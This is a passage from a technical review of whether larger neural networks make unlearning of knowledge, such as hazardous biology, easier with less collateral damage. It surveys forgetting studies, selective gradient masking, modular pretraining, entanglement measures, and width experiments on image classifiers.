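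The falling overlap between classes supports the claim that larger networks make knowledge removal easier more directly than any finding about individual features. The ResNets became deeper but not wider, so the overlap can't have fallen because random directions had more dimensions to spread into. Pretraining must have arranged the classes differently in the larger networks.

But the average overlap mixes easy pairs, such as cats and ships, with hard ones, such as cats and dogs, which are the analogue of chemistry and biology. A fall in the average doesn't show that the hard pairs separated. Ramasesh and colleagues call the overlap suggestive and, at most, a partial explanation of why larger models forget less.

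*An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) also found less forgetting in larger models and in models pretrained on more varied text, over sequences of 5 and 15 diverse tasks. According to the literature review in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), one proposed reason is that pretraining leaves the weights in a flatter region of the loss, where moderate changes to the weights do little harm. This is a rival to the explanation that larger models store abilities more separately, because a flat region would protect old abilities even if the network stored them in heavily overlapping form.

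### Language models from 3 to 80 billion parameters

Ramasesh and colleagues ran only preliminary tests on language models. They report a similar trend, but without the steep gains of their main image experiment, where the error fell almost in proportion to the number of parameters. Later work on much larger language models is less encouraging.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions. They measured forgetting with six unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding. They trained many versions under different settings, kept those within two accuracy points of the best available trade-off between chemistry accuracy and forgetting, and fitted a curve through them. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off was the same at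 all three sizes, and reaching high accuracy on the chemistry questions required a substantial loss on the other benchmarks. The experiment covered one task and a fivefold range of sizes, compared with a fifteenfold range in the image experiments, so it could have missed a weak effect of size but probably not a strong one.

Their main finding was that, across training methods, forgetting depended on how far fine-tuning had moved the model's answers on the new task, which is one reason size might not help. They measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A simple function of the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image network. In the image network, the size of the change in the weights or internal activity explained at most 58%.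 If this relationship holds across model sizes, a larger model forgets less only when it has to change its answers less, for example because it could already do most of the new task.

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned seven models on legal or medical material with the same settings: Qwen 3 with 4, 14 and 80 billion parameters, Llama with 8 and 70 billion, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. It tested each model on 28 benchmarks and recorded every result as a percentage change from the original model. Training on example answers lowered scores by about 13% on average. Direct preference optimization, which NPO is named after, lowered them by less than 3% under matched conditions.

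In tests of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, forgetting had no consistent relation to size and depended more on the model family. After training on example answers to legal questions, scores for knowledge and skills fell by 11.3% in the Gemma models and 4.3% in the Llama models, while the Qwen models were stable. In multilingual tests, the Llama models lost up to 29.4%, again with no consistent effect of size.

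*CapTrack* did find that small and medium models lost more mathematical ability than large ones, and that smaller models made more errors in citing sources. The comparison is rough, though, because each family has only two or three sizes, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model uses only part of its network for each token, and the same training settings may disrupt small and large models by different amounts. The results are decent evidence against a large, general benefit of size, but they are too limited to rule out or confirm a modest one.

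One of its results shows that a single exam can miss collateral damage. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher than before on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, but 16.4% lower on multilingual robustness.

### Width and how far the features move

Researchers also disagree about networks trained from scratch. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found that width has a surprisingly large effect on forgetting, and the review in *Simple and Scalable Strategies* reports that wider networks forget less than deeper ones with the same number of parameters. Wenger and colleagues replied in 2023 that the benefit disappears when the networks train for longer.

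*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) explains both results by how much a network's features change during training. In the lazy regime, the features hardly change and the network learns a task through many tiny adjustments to its weights, while in the rich regime the features change to suit the task. With the standard setup, widening a network makes it lazier. The maximal update parameterization instead rescales the output and the learning rate so that the features change by a similar amount at every width.

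Graldi and colleagues trained six-layer ResNets from scratch, with widths of 64 and up, on a sequence of tasks from the same ten-class image set that Ramasesh and colleagues used. They measured the relative drop in accuracy on earlier tasks so that differences in starting accuracy didn't distort the comparison. Under the standard set-up, wider networks forgot less. Under the alternative, width made no difference, and the curves for the wider networks almost coincided.

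They also varied the amount of feature learning directly, using a number $\gamma_0$ that runs from near 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich). Forgetting stayed low up to about 0.1 and then rose sharply, and overall accuracy was best at about 0.1 regardless of width. The standard set-up in effect shrinks $\gamma_0$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$, so quadrupling the width halves $\gamma_0$. This also explains Wenger and colleagues' result, because long training eventually changes the features even in a wide network.

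Their networks had no pretraining, so these findings don't overturn those of Ramasesh and colleagues. But they do suggest a problem with comparing unlearning across network widths. When the same data is unlearned with the same settings, a wide network may suffer less collateral damage than a narrow one, and also forget less of the target, simply because its features move less. RMU, however, can't stay in the lazy regime on the forget set, since its forget loss falls only when the activations there change.

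### Spare capacity

The results may also conflict because parameter count matters only relative to the amount of training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Forgetting in Language Models* that modern language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Training that makes the best use of compute takes 7 to 20 tokens per parameter, but developers who want a small model that is cheap to run may use up to 60,000. Such a model has little capacity left, so new information has to overwrite old.

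Marek and colleagues fine-tuned models of 6 million parameters on Spanish. One, pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. Another, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, got worse at English with every gain in Spanish. The researchers then pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss and found that the larger ones forgot less.

Because the losses were matched in this way, the larger models had trained on less text, which is the reverse of normal practice. The advantage may therefore be much smaller between models that people use, which could partly explain why *RL's Razor* and *CapTrack* found so little.

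Size also mattered less than replay. In replay, the model keeps training on old data, or on text it generates itself, so that its predictions on that text stay the same. This removed most of the forgetting at every size, although larger models still did somewhat better. The retain term in most unlearning methods is a form of replay, so results from plain fine-tuning probably overstate how much size would help in unlearning, at least for knowledge that the retain set covers.

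Harwani and Zheng (2026, *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*) studied the reverse problem, in which early training makes it harder to learn something later. They trained small fully connected networks of varying width on images of digits, clothing and Japanese characters. Some networks trained first on random labels and others on correct ones, and then all went through the same long second phase with mostly correct labels. Among the narrow networks, those that started with random labels ended up clearly less accurate, but this gap nearly vanished in the widest networks. The wider networks also tended to use different units for the two phases, which again looks like separate storage. But when they counted only the most active units, the overlap rose again in the larger networks.

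Harwani and Zheng extended the experiment to language models with about 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. They widened the layers from 1,088 to 3,456 units, kept the depth at seven layers, and trained larger models on more text. At all three sizes, models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at English than models that began with English. Harwani and Zheng attribute this to the models having too little capacity for their data.

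That explanation is doubtful. Their training schedule gives the largest model only about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter, and a token is usually several bytes long, so by Marek and colleagues' figures the model should have had plenty of capacity. A simpler explanation is that English made up 87.5% of the training steps for the models that began with English and 37.5% for the others. The language-model results are therefore weak evidence about scale in either direction, and they measure how well a model learns new data rather than how well it retains old data.

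### Why this says little about unlearning

Unlearning biology differs from the new tasks in the image-classifier experiments, so those results may not show that a larger model can do it with less damage to its other abilities. Learning to recognise ships doesn't require a network to change its answers about cats, and Ramasesh and colleagues even gave each task its own output layer in the main experiment. Unlearning requires opposite behaviour on similar inputs, since the model must fail on a question about bacteria and succeed on one about antibiotics.

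It also matters what exactly the larger network resists. Take one small training step on the forget loss, with learning rate $\eta$. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the forget loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the loss on retained knowledge. To a first approximation, the step lowers the forget loss by $\eta\lVert g_f\rVert^2$ and raises the retained loss by $-\eta\, g_f\cdot g_r$. The damage per unit of forgetting is then

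$$\frac{-\,g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}$$

If a larger network stores biology and chemistry more separately, the gradients for the two subjects should be closer to orthogonal, and the ratio of chemistry knowledge lost to biology knowledge lost should shrink. But if each update changes less of what the larger network does, it will lose less of both subjects per update, and the ratio can stay the same. Such a network would resist both accidental and deliberate forgetting. Removing its biology knowledge would take more steps or a higher learning rate, and might damage its chemistry knowledge just as much.

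The possible reasons larger models forget less have different implications for targeted removal. Separate representations would protect chemistry while biology is removed, but a flat region of the loss or lazy features would protect knowledge of both subjects. Spare capacity wouldn't obviously help, because removing knowledge doesn't require room for anything new.

None of these studies tested whether models that resist accidental forgetting also resist unlearning. Thede and colleagues note that their benchmarks could assess knowledge editing, but they used them only for fine-tuning. A direct test would measure how much pretrained models of different sizes forget during fine-tuning, then unlearn one subject from the same models and compare the damage at equal amounts of forgetting. If the models that forget least during fine-tuning also need the strongest unlearning, and suffer no less damage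 at equal forgetting, their resistance to forgetting is not evidence that size makes removal easier.

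## Language models trained to keep biology knowledge separate

The argument that size helps assumes that removing knowledge does less collateral damage when a network stores it separately. The fine-tuning experiments couldn't test this because the researchers had no control over how separately their networks stored knowledge. Selective gradient masking provides that control. Shilov and colleagues used this training method to confine biology to a reserved part of their Wikipedia model and then delete that part. Other researchers have used it to train a set of networks that mix biology with other knowledge to different degrees.

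### How selective gradient masking works

A typical language model is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and an MLP, a set of units that processes each position in the text separately. The Wikipedia model has 16 layers, with 32 heads and 4,096 MLP units in each. Shilov and colleagues reserved one head and 64 units in every layer for biology. Based on the model's dimensions, these heads and units contain about 4.2 million parameters, or 1.7% of the total.

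Each training step has a forward pass, in which the network predicts the next word, and a backward pass, which computes how every parameter should change to improve the prediction. Selective gradient masking alters one pass or the other, depending on the text.

| Kind of text | Forward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole network | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as not biology | Reserved part switched off | Only the others |
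| Unlabelled | Whole network | All of them |

For a biology article, the method computes updates to all the parameters, then discards the updates outside the reserved part. The rest of the network still helps predict the article but learns nothing from it. For articles on other subjects, the method switches off the reserved part, which prepares the rest of the network to work without it after deletion.

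The classifier marked 3.7% of the Wikipedia text as biology. Shilov and colleagues treated a random tenth of the remaining text as labelled non-biology and left the other nine tenths unlabelled. If the classifier marks an article on penicillin as medicine, the article will usually be in the unlabelled group, and training on the biology in it can change any part of the network.

Most of the biology in unlabelled text still seems to end up in the reserved part of the model. Cloud and colleagues, who proposed the original version of the method in *Gradient Routing*, call this absorption. The reserved units first learn to respond to biology from the labelled examples. When the model then reads an unlabelled passage about biology, those units are already active and predict much of the text. This leaves little error for the other parameters to correct, so they learn little from the passage.

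Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and confined what it learned about predicting "California" to a single dimension of its internal activity. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, although the method had targeted only "California". This spread to related words helps catch mislabelled text, but it also puts adjacent knowledge at risk. If units reserved for biology absorb chemistry in the same way, deleting them will damage the model's chemistry.

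Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the reserved subject. They switched off the masking and measured how strongly new text would change each group of parameters, relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish text mainly changed the reserved parameters, but English text changed the other parameters only slightly more than Spanish text did. They suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. The measurement supports the first half of the explanation, that Spanish is learned mainly in the reserved parameters, better than the second half, that it leaves the others unchanged.

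The original gradient routing method blocked the learning signal at the activations of some layers instead of at the parameters. This disrupts training more, because earlier layers depend on the blocked signal, and it still lets the unwanted text change some of the unreserved weights. On Wikipedia, its losses at the end of training were about the same as the weak filter's losses 20% of the way through training.

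### Leakage and model size

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage on the same bilingual stories. The stories came from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models, and an AI model translated them into Spanish. Because they knew the language of every story, they could choose how much Spanish to leave unlabelled. They define leakage as

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same Spanish loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens that the masked model trained on}}$$

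To find the numerator, they trained ordinary models of the same size on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish. This gave a curve of Spanish loss against the amount of Spanish text. They then trained a model with masking, deleted its reserved part, and used the curve to find how much Spanish text would give an ordinary model the same Spanish loss.

In one worked example, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.007. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from every Spanish token the filter misses.

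Leakage in the largest model, with 64 million parameters, stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Larger models leaked less than smaller ones at every rate of missing labels. This is the most direct evidence that separation improves with size when training is designed to separate knowledge, but several things besides size changed across the four models. The table gives the dimensions Shilov and colleagues report and two shares calculated from them.

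| Parameters | Layer width | Layers | Reserved share of MLP units | Word vectors' share of parameters | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 128 | 6 | 12.5% | 83% | 3,989 |
| 18 million | 256 | 6 | 6.3% | 72% | 9,204 |
| 34 million | 384 | 8 | 4.2% | 57% | 17,484 |
| 64 million | 512 | 12 | 3.1% | 40% | 33,120 |

The reserved part always had one head and 64 MLP units per layer, so its share of the MLP shrank as the models grew. This probably doesn't explain the result, since a smaller share should make it harder to keep Spanish in the reserved part.

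The word vectors, which give every word piece its starting representation, are a more plausible confounder. Shilov and colleagues let both languages change them because Spanish uses many word pieces that English doesn't. Spanish text could therefore change 83% of the parameters in the smallest model, however the text was labelled, compared with 40% in the largest. This difference could explain part of the fall in leakage, but it would matter much less in a model with billions of parameters.

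The amount of training text also grew about eightfold. At a fixed rate of missing labels, the largest model therefore saw about eight times as many unlabelled Spanish tokens as the smallest, and these tokens are the denominator of the leakage ratio. If the ratio fell less than eightfold, the largest model learned the equivalent of more Spanish tokens than the smallest. Larger models also learn more from each token, so even an equal number of leaked tokens would leave the larger model better at Spanish. Shilov and colleagues report the ratio at each size but not the loss on Spanish, so the trend doesn't establish that larger models ended up knowing less Spanish.

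The loss may overstate how much a model has forgotten. After the deletion, a model can appear to have lost most of its Spanish because it assigns extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which a simple adjustment would fix. In their other experiments, Shilov and colleagues correct for this by training one extra number per word piece after the deletion. They left out the correction when measuring leakage, to keep the comparison between model sizes simple, so the leakage figures are probably somewhat too low. It isn't clear whether the error is larger for big models or small ones.

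The task was also easier than removing biology. Spanish and English share few words, so a short snippet is enough for the network to identify the language. Spanish made up about 60% of the training tokens, whereas biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia text, and hazardous knowledge would be rarer still. Absorption depends on the reserved units becoming useful early in training, which may not happen for a subject that is rare in the training data.

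### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method, GRAM, over a much wider range of sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds small extra MLPs, called modules, to every layer, one for each sensitive subject: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The main network, or core, is always active. During training, a module is active on text about its subject, and occasionally on other text so that the core adapts to its presence. Training on sensitive text always updates the module for its subject, and updates the core with a fixed probability, which was one half in the main experiment with 800 million parameters. Removing a subject means switching off its module.

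GRAM's results are reported as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model trained on everything needed to reach the same loss. An ordinary model has a ratio of 1, and a lower ratio means less knowledge. With the virology module on and the other three off, the ratios for the core text and virology stayed roughly steady as model size increased, while the ratio for the three removed subjects fell. These results closely followed those of models that had never trained on the removed subjects.

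The ratio also fell in the never-taught models, which had no knowledge of those subjects to separate, so the fall is not good evidence that larger networks separate knowledge better. Roland and colleagues suggest another explanation. A small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text, so it loses little when it never sees cybersecurity papers. A larger ordinary model learns more that is specific to cybersecurity, so the gap between it and a model without that training widens. If this explanation is right, the trend is little evidence of how a network stores its knowledge.

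The more relevant comparison is between GRAM and the never-taught models on the text that both should keep. GRAM stayed close to them at every size, which is a good result for the method but leaves little room for an advantage that grows with size. The test was also poorly suited to finding such an advantage, because Roland and colleagues averaged over all the core text, which combines web pages, computer code and scientific papers. That average could hide damage to the material most closely related to the removed subjects.

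Roland and colleagues also tried to recover the removed subjects by fine-tuning each model on about 500,000 tokens of the relevant text. Larger models recovered less. But the fine-tuning sample was the same size for every model, while the amount of sensitive text in the original training grew with model size. Assuming every model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, as their 800-million-parameter model was, the sample was about 20% as large as the original text on one subject for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. They point out that this fraction shrinks. The shrinking fraction would make larger models look more resistant even if size had no effect on how well the removal worked.

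They trained the 2-billion and 5-billion-parameter models only once each. The largest did unexpectedly well on virology, which they attribute to a poor choice of settings for that size. Their strongest evidence for absorption comes from a single size, 800 million parameters. When they labelled only half of the training text for these models, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. No one has tested whether this advantage grows with size, as the leakage experiment would predict. Judging by *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), no published experiment has used gradient routing to separate knowledge during pretraining in a larger model than theirs. That paper puts the previous maximum at 5 billion parameters, and its own experiments confine behaviours to add-ons on a frozen model.

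### What happens to biology in the Wikipedia model

For the Wikipedia model, Shilov and colleagues measured damage separately for biology, for the adjacent subjects of medicine, chemistry and environment, and for general knowledge such as history and culture. They trained four ordinary models with 34 to 254 million parameters and fitted curves of the form $\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, which relate the loss $\ell$ on each group of subjects to the training compute $C$. They used these curves to calculate a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less compute.

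| Method | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters' penalties on general knowledge are negative because the filtered models used the compute they saved to train on more text about other subjects. Masking removed the most biology. Its 99% penalty corresponds to 1% of the ordinary model's compute, while the weak filter's 95% penalty corresponds to 5%, a fivefold difference.

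However, masking removed much more adjacent knowledge than the weak filter did. Shilov and colleagues emphasise that at any given loss on the adjacent subjects, the masked model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. That is the fairer comparison of the trade-off, because the weak filter leaves in all the biology that medical and chemical articles contain. Still, the masked model lost a good deal of medicine and chemistry. Some of this damage is unavoidable because biology articles teach some chemistry, which is presumably why the weak filter also removes some adjacent knowledge. The rest may come from absorption, if the reserved units learned things that medicine and biology share. The pattern was similar when the researchers removed military knowledge instead, with history, biography and transport as the adjacent subjects.

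To test whether the biology knowledge was really gone, they then fine-tuned the whole network on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss was as low as that of a model trained on everything. After RMU, this took 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. After masking, it took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, which is about two thirds of all the biology text in the original training set. The strictly filtered model also took 350 steps, and the weakly filtered one took 325.

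The filtered models had seen much less biology, so they approximate a model of the same size that was never taught it. The masked model took as long to relearn biology as the filtered models took to learn it, which suggests that deletion removed most of the knowledge rather than hiding it. The sevenfold gap between masking and RMU is less precise, because Shilov and colleagues report only one RMU configuration, and RMU might have done better or worse with different settings.

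The masked model may have been slow to relearn biology only because it was a slightly worse model overall. To check, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with earlier versions of the filtered models whose general knowledge was no better than the masked model's. The masked model then relearned biology at about the same rate as the weakly filtered one. The masked model's biology loss fell faster at first, so they infer that the method had removed some of the biology only superficially.

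With only one model size, the test can't reveal whether masking keeps its advantage over RMU as models grow.

### Six models with different amounts of entanglement

Masking and deletion together show that a network can store biology separately and lose it fairly cleanly. They don't show whether separation helps the ordinary unlearning methods that developers would apply to an existing model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They used masking only to vary how entangled the knowledge was, and never deleted the reserved part. They trained six models on Wikipedia, each with 254 million parameters, switching from ordinary training to masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps.

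To measure entanglement, they fed each model 1,024 passages from each group of subjects, averaged the activity in the final layer over each passage, and scaled the result to length 1. Every passage thus became a point, and each group of subjects became a cloud of points. They compared the clouds in three ways:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud to the distance between the clouds. A lower score means less entanglement.
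- Maximum mean discrepancy maps the points into a much larger space, where it measures the distance between the averages of the two clouds. This lets it detect differences in shape as well as position.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the clouds onto 512 random lines and measures how far the points on each line would have to move to turn one cloud into the other.

By all three measures, biology became more separate from the other subjects as the share of masked training increased. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fell into a more entangled group and a less entangled one. Biology separated about two thirds as much from adjacent subjects as from unrelated ones.

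They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent runs training backwards on the biology text, with less weight on words to which the model already gives a low probability, while training normally on the retain set. Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their starting values, which is meant to erase knowledge that the retain set doesn't cover. The third method was RMU. They tried four to six settings per method, with five random seeds each, and compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means that the typical probability given to the correct next word had fallen by about a third.

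With weighted gradient ascent, the less entangled models lost about a quarter as much of the knowledge they were meant to keep as the model trained without masking. The reduction was also about fourfold with RMU, but RMU did so little damage that the absolute differences were tiny, and the model with 20% masking did as well as the less entangled group. With weight divergence regularization, the damage was lower by a factor of only 1.3, and the margins of error overlapped.

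Results for adjacent knowledge were weaker overall, though not for every method. Weighted gradient ascent again did about a quarter as much damage in the less entangled models as in the more entangled ones. Average damage from weight divergence regularization followed the expected order across the six models, but the differences were within the margin of error. Damage from RMU followed no clear order, and Wybitul and colleagues think it was too small for them to detect a pattern. The adjacent subjects were also a harder test because they were not in the retain set, so the unlearning procedure did nothing to protect them.

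This is good evidence that separation reduces collateral damage, since the data and unlearning methods were the same for all six models. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a small set of parameters. Unlearning updates computed on biology text may mostly change those parameters, which could protect the rest of the network even without low entanglement. Concentration and low entanglement often occur together, but ordinary training could produce one without the other.

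Masking also makes a model worse at biology before any unlearning. In Shilov and colleagues' original experiment, the masked model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology even with its reserved part intact. Wybitul and colleagues used almost the same configuration, so their most heavily masked model probably began with much less biology knowledge than the others. They measured each model's losses relative to its own starting point, but raising the loss by 0.4 does not remove the same knowledge from a model that starts with a lot as from one that starts with very little. It is hard to tell which models this favours.

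The three measures are taken at the final layer and show how well the network distinguishes biology passages from other passages. A network could distinguish them perfectly while using many of the same weights to process both. So even if larger ordinary models scored as less entangled on these measures, researchers would still need to test whether unlearning does less damage in them.

The experiment supports the claim that unlearning does less damage to less entangled networks. It can't show that larger models are easier to unlearn from, because all six models are the same size. Testing whether larger models are less entangled would require the same measurements on ordinary models of several sizes. Even if entanglement does fall with size, the benefit could be small, because most of the drop in damage in this experiment was between the two groups of models, and modest changes in entanglement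 within either group made little difference.

### Separating knowledge through the training text or the unlearning loss

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) changed how separately a model stores its knowledge by changing the wording of the training text, without reserving any parameters. They fine-tuned language models with 2, 7 and 8 billion parameters on facts about invented people, then unlearned some of the facts with gradient ascent or task vectors. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model intensively on the unwanted facts and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

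Each unlearning attempt was scored from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the model lost the unwanted facts and the other facts at the same rate. When each training passage was a short biography containing both facts to forget and facts to keep, most scores on the family-relations dataset were close to 0.5, so the unlearning was barely selective. Scores rose by 0.02 to 0.13 when the facts to forget were everything about certain people, so that no biography mixed the two kinds. They rose by 0.09 to 0.14 when the biographies still mixed them but stated each fact in its own sentence. Teaching each fact in several wordings made unlearning as good or better in 44 of 48 comparisons.

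This suggests that entanglement depends partly on how the training text presents the facts. If a biology fact and a chemistry fact appear together in an article on penicillin, they may be hard to separate in a network of any size, because it learned them from the same sentences. However, Wu and colleagues inferred the entanglement from the text and the unlearning results, without looking inside the models. They also tested only one size from each of three model families, so their results can't establish a trend with size. The models learned the facts through fine-tuning, which may store knowledge differently from pretraining.

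Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, instead changed the unlearning loss. Their extra term pulls the representation of each unwanted passage towards that of a paraphrase and pushes it away from retained passages. Up to a constant factor, the term for one unwanted passage and one retained passage is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{s(z_f, z_f^{+}) - s(z_f, z_r)}{\tau}\right)$$

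where $z_f$, $z_f^{+}$ and $z_r$ are the model's representations of the unwanted passage, its paraphrase and the retained passage, $s$ is their cosine similarity, $\sigma$ is the function from SimNPO that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to the difference. Retained passages that resemble the unwanted one get the most weight, so the push is strongest exactly where adjacent knowledge is at risk.

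Adding this term reduced entanglement by up to 88% and improved the overall unlearning score in all 25 combinations of methods and benchmarks, on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The drop in entanglement alone proves little, since the loss trains the model to produce it. More usefully, applying the term first, with no forgetting objective, made a later run of ordinary unlearning work better. Neither the model size nor the forgetting method had changed, so the separation, or something else that the extra training changed, must have helped. This agrees with the findings of Wybitul and colleagues and extends them to existing models at least ten times larger.

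Pushing unwanted passages away from the rest could also suppress knowledge rather than remove it, as RMU may, if the network just learns to send those passages somewhere that later layers can't use. Tang and Khanna report that their term made the forgotten knowledge harder to recover by fine-tuning, which is evidence against this. However, they compared it with methods that are easy to reverse. After plain SimNPO, 32 fine-tuning steps undid more than half of the forgetting.

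## Unlearning in image classifiers of different widths

Wybitul and colleagues varied entanglement at a single model size. Alon and Dar (2025) instead varied model size and then unlearned from each network. They used image classifiers, which require far less compute for this experiment than language models, and changed only the width, keeping the depth and training images fixed.

Alon and Dar used three convolutional networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the simpler AllCNN. Each layer of these networks consists of channels, and each channel detects one pattern anywhere in the image. Alon and Dar varied the width by multiplying the number of channels in every layer by a scale between 0.01 and 1. The layers of ResNet-18 have 64 to 512 channels at full width and 6 to 51 at a scale of 0.1. The training images came from CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships), Lacuna-10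 (faces of ten celebrities) and, for ResNet-18 only, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the forget set was 200 training images.

A network is overparameterized if it has enough capacity to fit its training data perfectly. To find where overparameterization begins, Alon and Dar measured the width scale above which a network classified every training image correctly (99.9% of them for Tiny ImageNet).

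| Network | CIFAR-10 | Lacuna-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllCNN | 0.35 | 0.35 | not tested |
| ResNet-18 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.07 | not tested |

The number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width, so a ResNet-18 at a width scale of 0.2 has about 4% of the full network's 11 million parameters, or roughly 450,000. This is still enough to fit CIFAR-10.

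### Two goals and three methods

Alon and Dar judged unlearning by two goals. For privacy, an outsider should be unable to tell that the forgotten images were in the training set. They tested this with a membership inference attack, a simple classifier that uses the network's loss on an image to guess whether the network trained on it. The ideal attack accuracy is 0.5, which is no better than chance. The network should make about as many errors on the forgotten images as on similar images it has never seen.

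In bias removal, the network has learned something harmful from the images to be forgotten. The aim is to make it misclassify them, so a higher error on the forget set is better.

Either goal is easy to reach by ruining the network, so Alon and Dar scored each attempt on a weighted combination of the goal and the error on test images. They repeated the comparison for several values of the weight $\lambda$.

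They tested three unlearning methods. NegGrad is essentially gradient difference applied to an image classifier. SCRUB trains the network to match its original version's outputs on retained images and to diverge from them on forgotten ones. L1-sparsity unlearning continues training on the retained images alone while penalizing the sum of the absolute values of the weights, in the hope that weights not needed for those images will shrink toward zero.

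Alon and Dar tuned each method separately at each width, trying 100 combinations of settings per network for SCRUB and 25 for each of the other two methods. Without separate tuning, a wide network can look robust simply because the same settings change it less, as Graldi and colleagues' results suggest.

### Wide networks did better on both goals

For privacy, overparameterized networks reached the best balance after unlearning, with low test error and a membership inference attack accuracy close to 0.5. Yet they were the least private before unlearning, since they had made almost no errors on the images to be forgotten but a fair number on unseen ones.

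Some narrow networks also looked private after unlearning, but they had been fairly private to begin with. They lacked the capacity to memorise individual images, so their error on the forget set was already close to their error on unseen images, and the unlearning method only had to avoid making them less private. These networks usually classified new images less accurately than the wide ones. A small language model that never learned much biology could likewise pass many tests of having forgotten it.

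For bias removal, the methods that use the forget set were better at raising the error on it in wide networks, without raising the test error too much. L1-sparsity unlearning failed, especially in wide networks. A wide network has memorised the biasing images, and further training on other images does little to make it forget them. A narrow network can't memorise them all, which protects it somewhat, though usually not enough.

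The failure of L1-sparsity unlearning is less of a defect than it sounds, because Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, designed the method to imitate retraining without the forget set. When they removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10 and retrained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the rest, it misclassified only 5.41% of the removed images. A good imitation of retraining will therefore classify nearly all the forgotten images correctly, which is the opposite of what bias removal requires.

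Wide networks classified new images better before any unlearning, so comparing test error afterwards credits them with an advantage they already had. The other part of Alon and Dar's analysis avoids this problem by comparing each network with its own earlier version.

### Changing predictions only near the forgotten images

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into decision regions, one or more for each class. Ideally, unlearning would change only the regions close to the forgotten images. To check whether it did, Alon and Dar took one forgotten and two retained training images at a time and considered the plane through all three, where each point is a mixture of the three images. They recorded the predicted class at every point of a 75 by 75 grid on each of 300 such planes, before and after unlearning.

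Let $f_0$ be the network before unlearning and $f_u$ the network after. Let $P_j^{\text{far}}$ be the grid points on plane $j$ that lie more than a distance $\delta$ from every forgotten image, and $P_j^{\text{near}}$ the remaining points. The similarity score is the share of far points where the prediction stayed the same, and the change score is the share of near points where it changed:

$$S_{\text{far}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{|P_j^{\text{far}}|}\sum_{x\in P_j^{\text{far}}} I\big(f_0(x)=f_u(x)\big)$$

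$$C_{\text{near}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{|P_j^{\text{near}}|}\sum_{x\in P_j^{\text{near}}} I\big(f_0(x)\neq f_u(x)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of planes, and $I$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For bias removal, both scores should be high. For privacy, they should match those of a retrained network of the same width, because retraining often leaves the prediction near a forgotten image unchanged.

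Overparameterized networks usually scored better on these two measures. For example, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the network at a width scale of 0.1 scored lower than the full-width network on both, meaning that unlearning changed more of what it should have left alone and less of what it should have changed.

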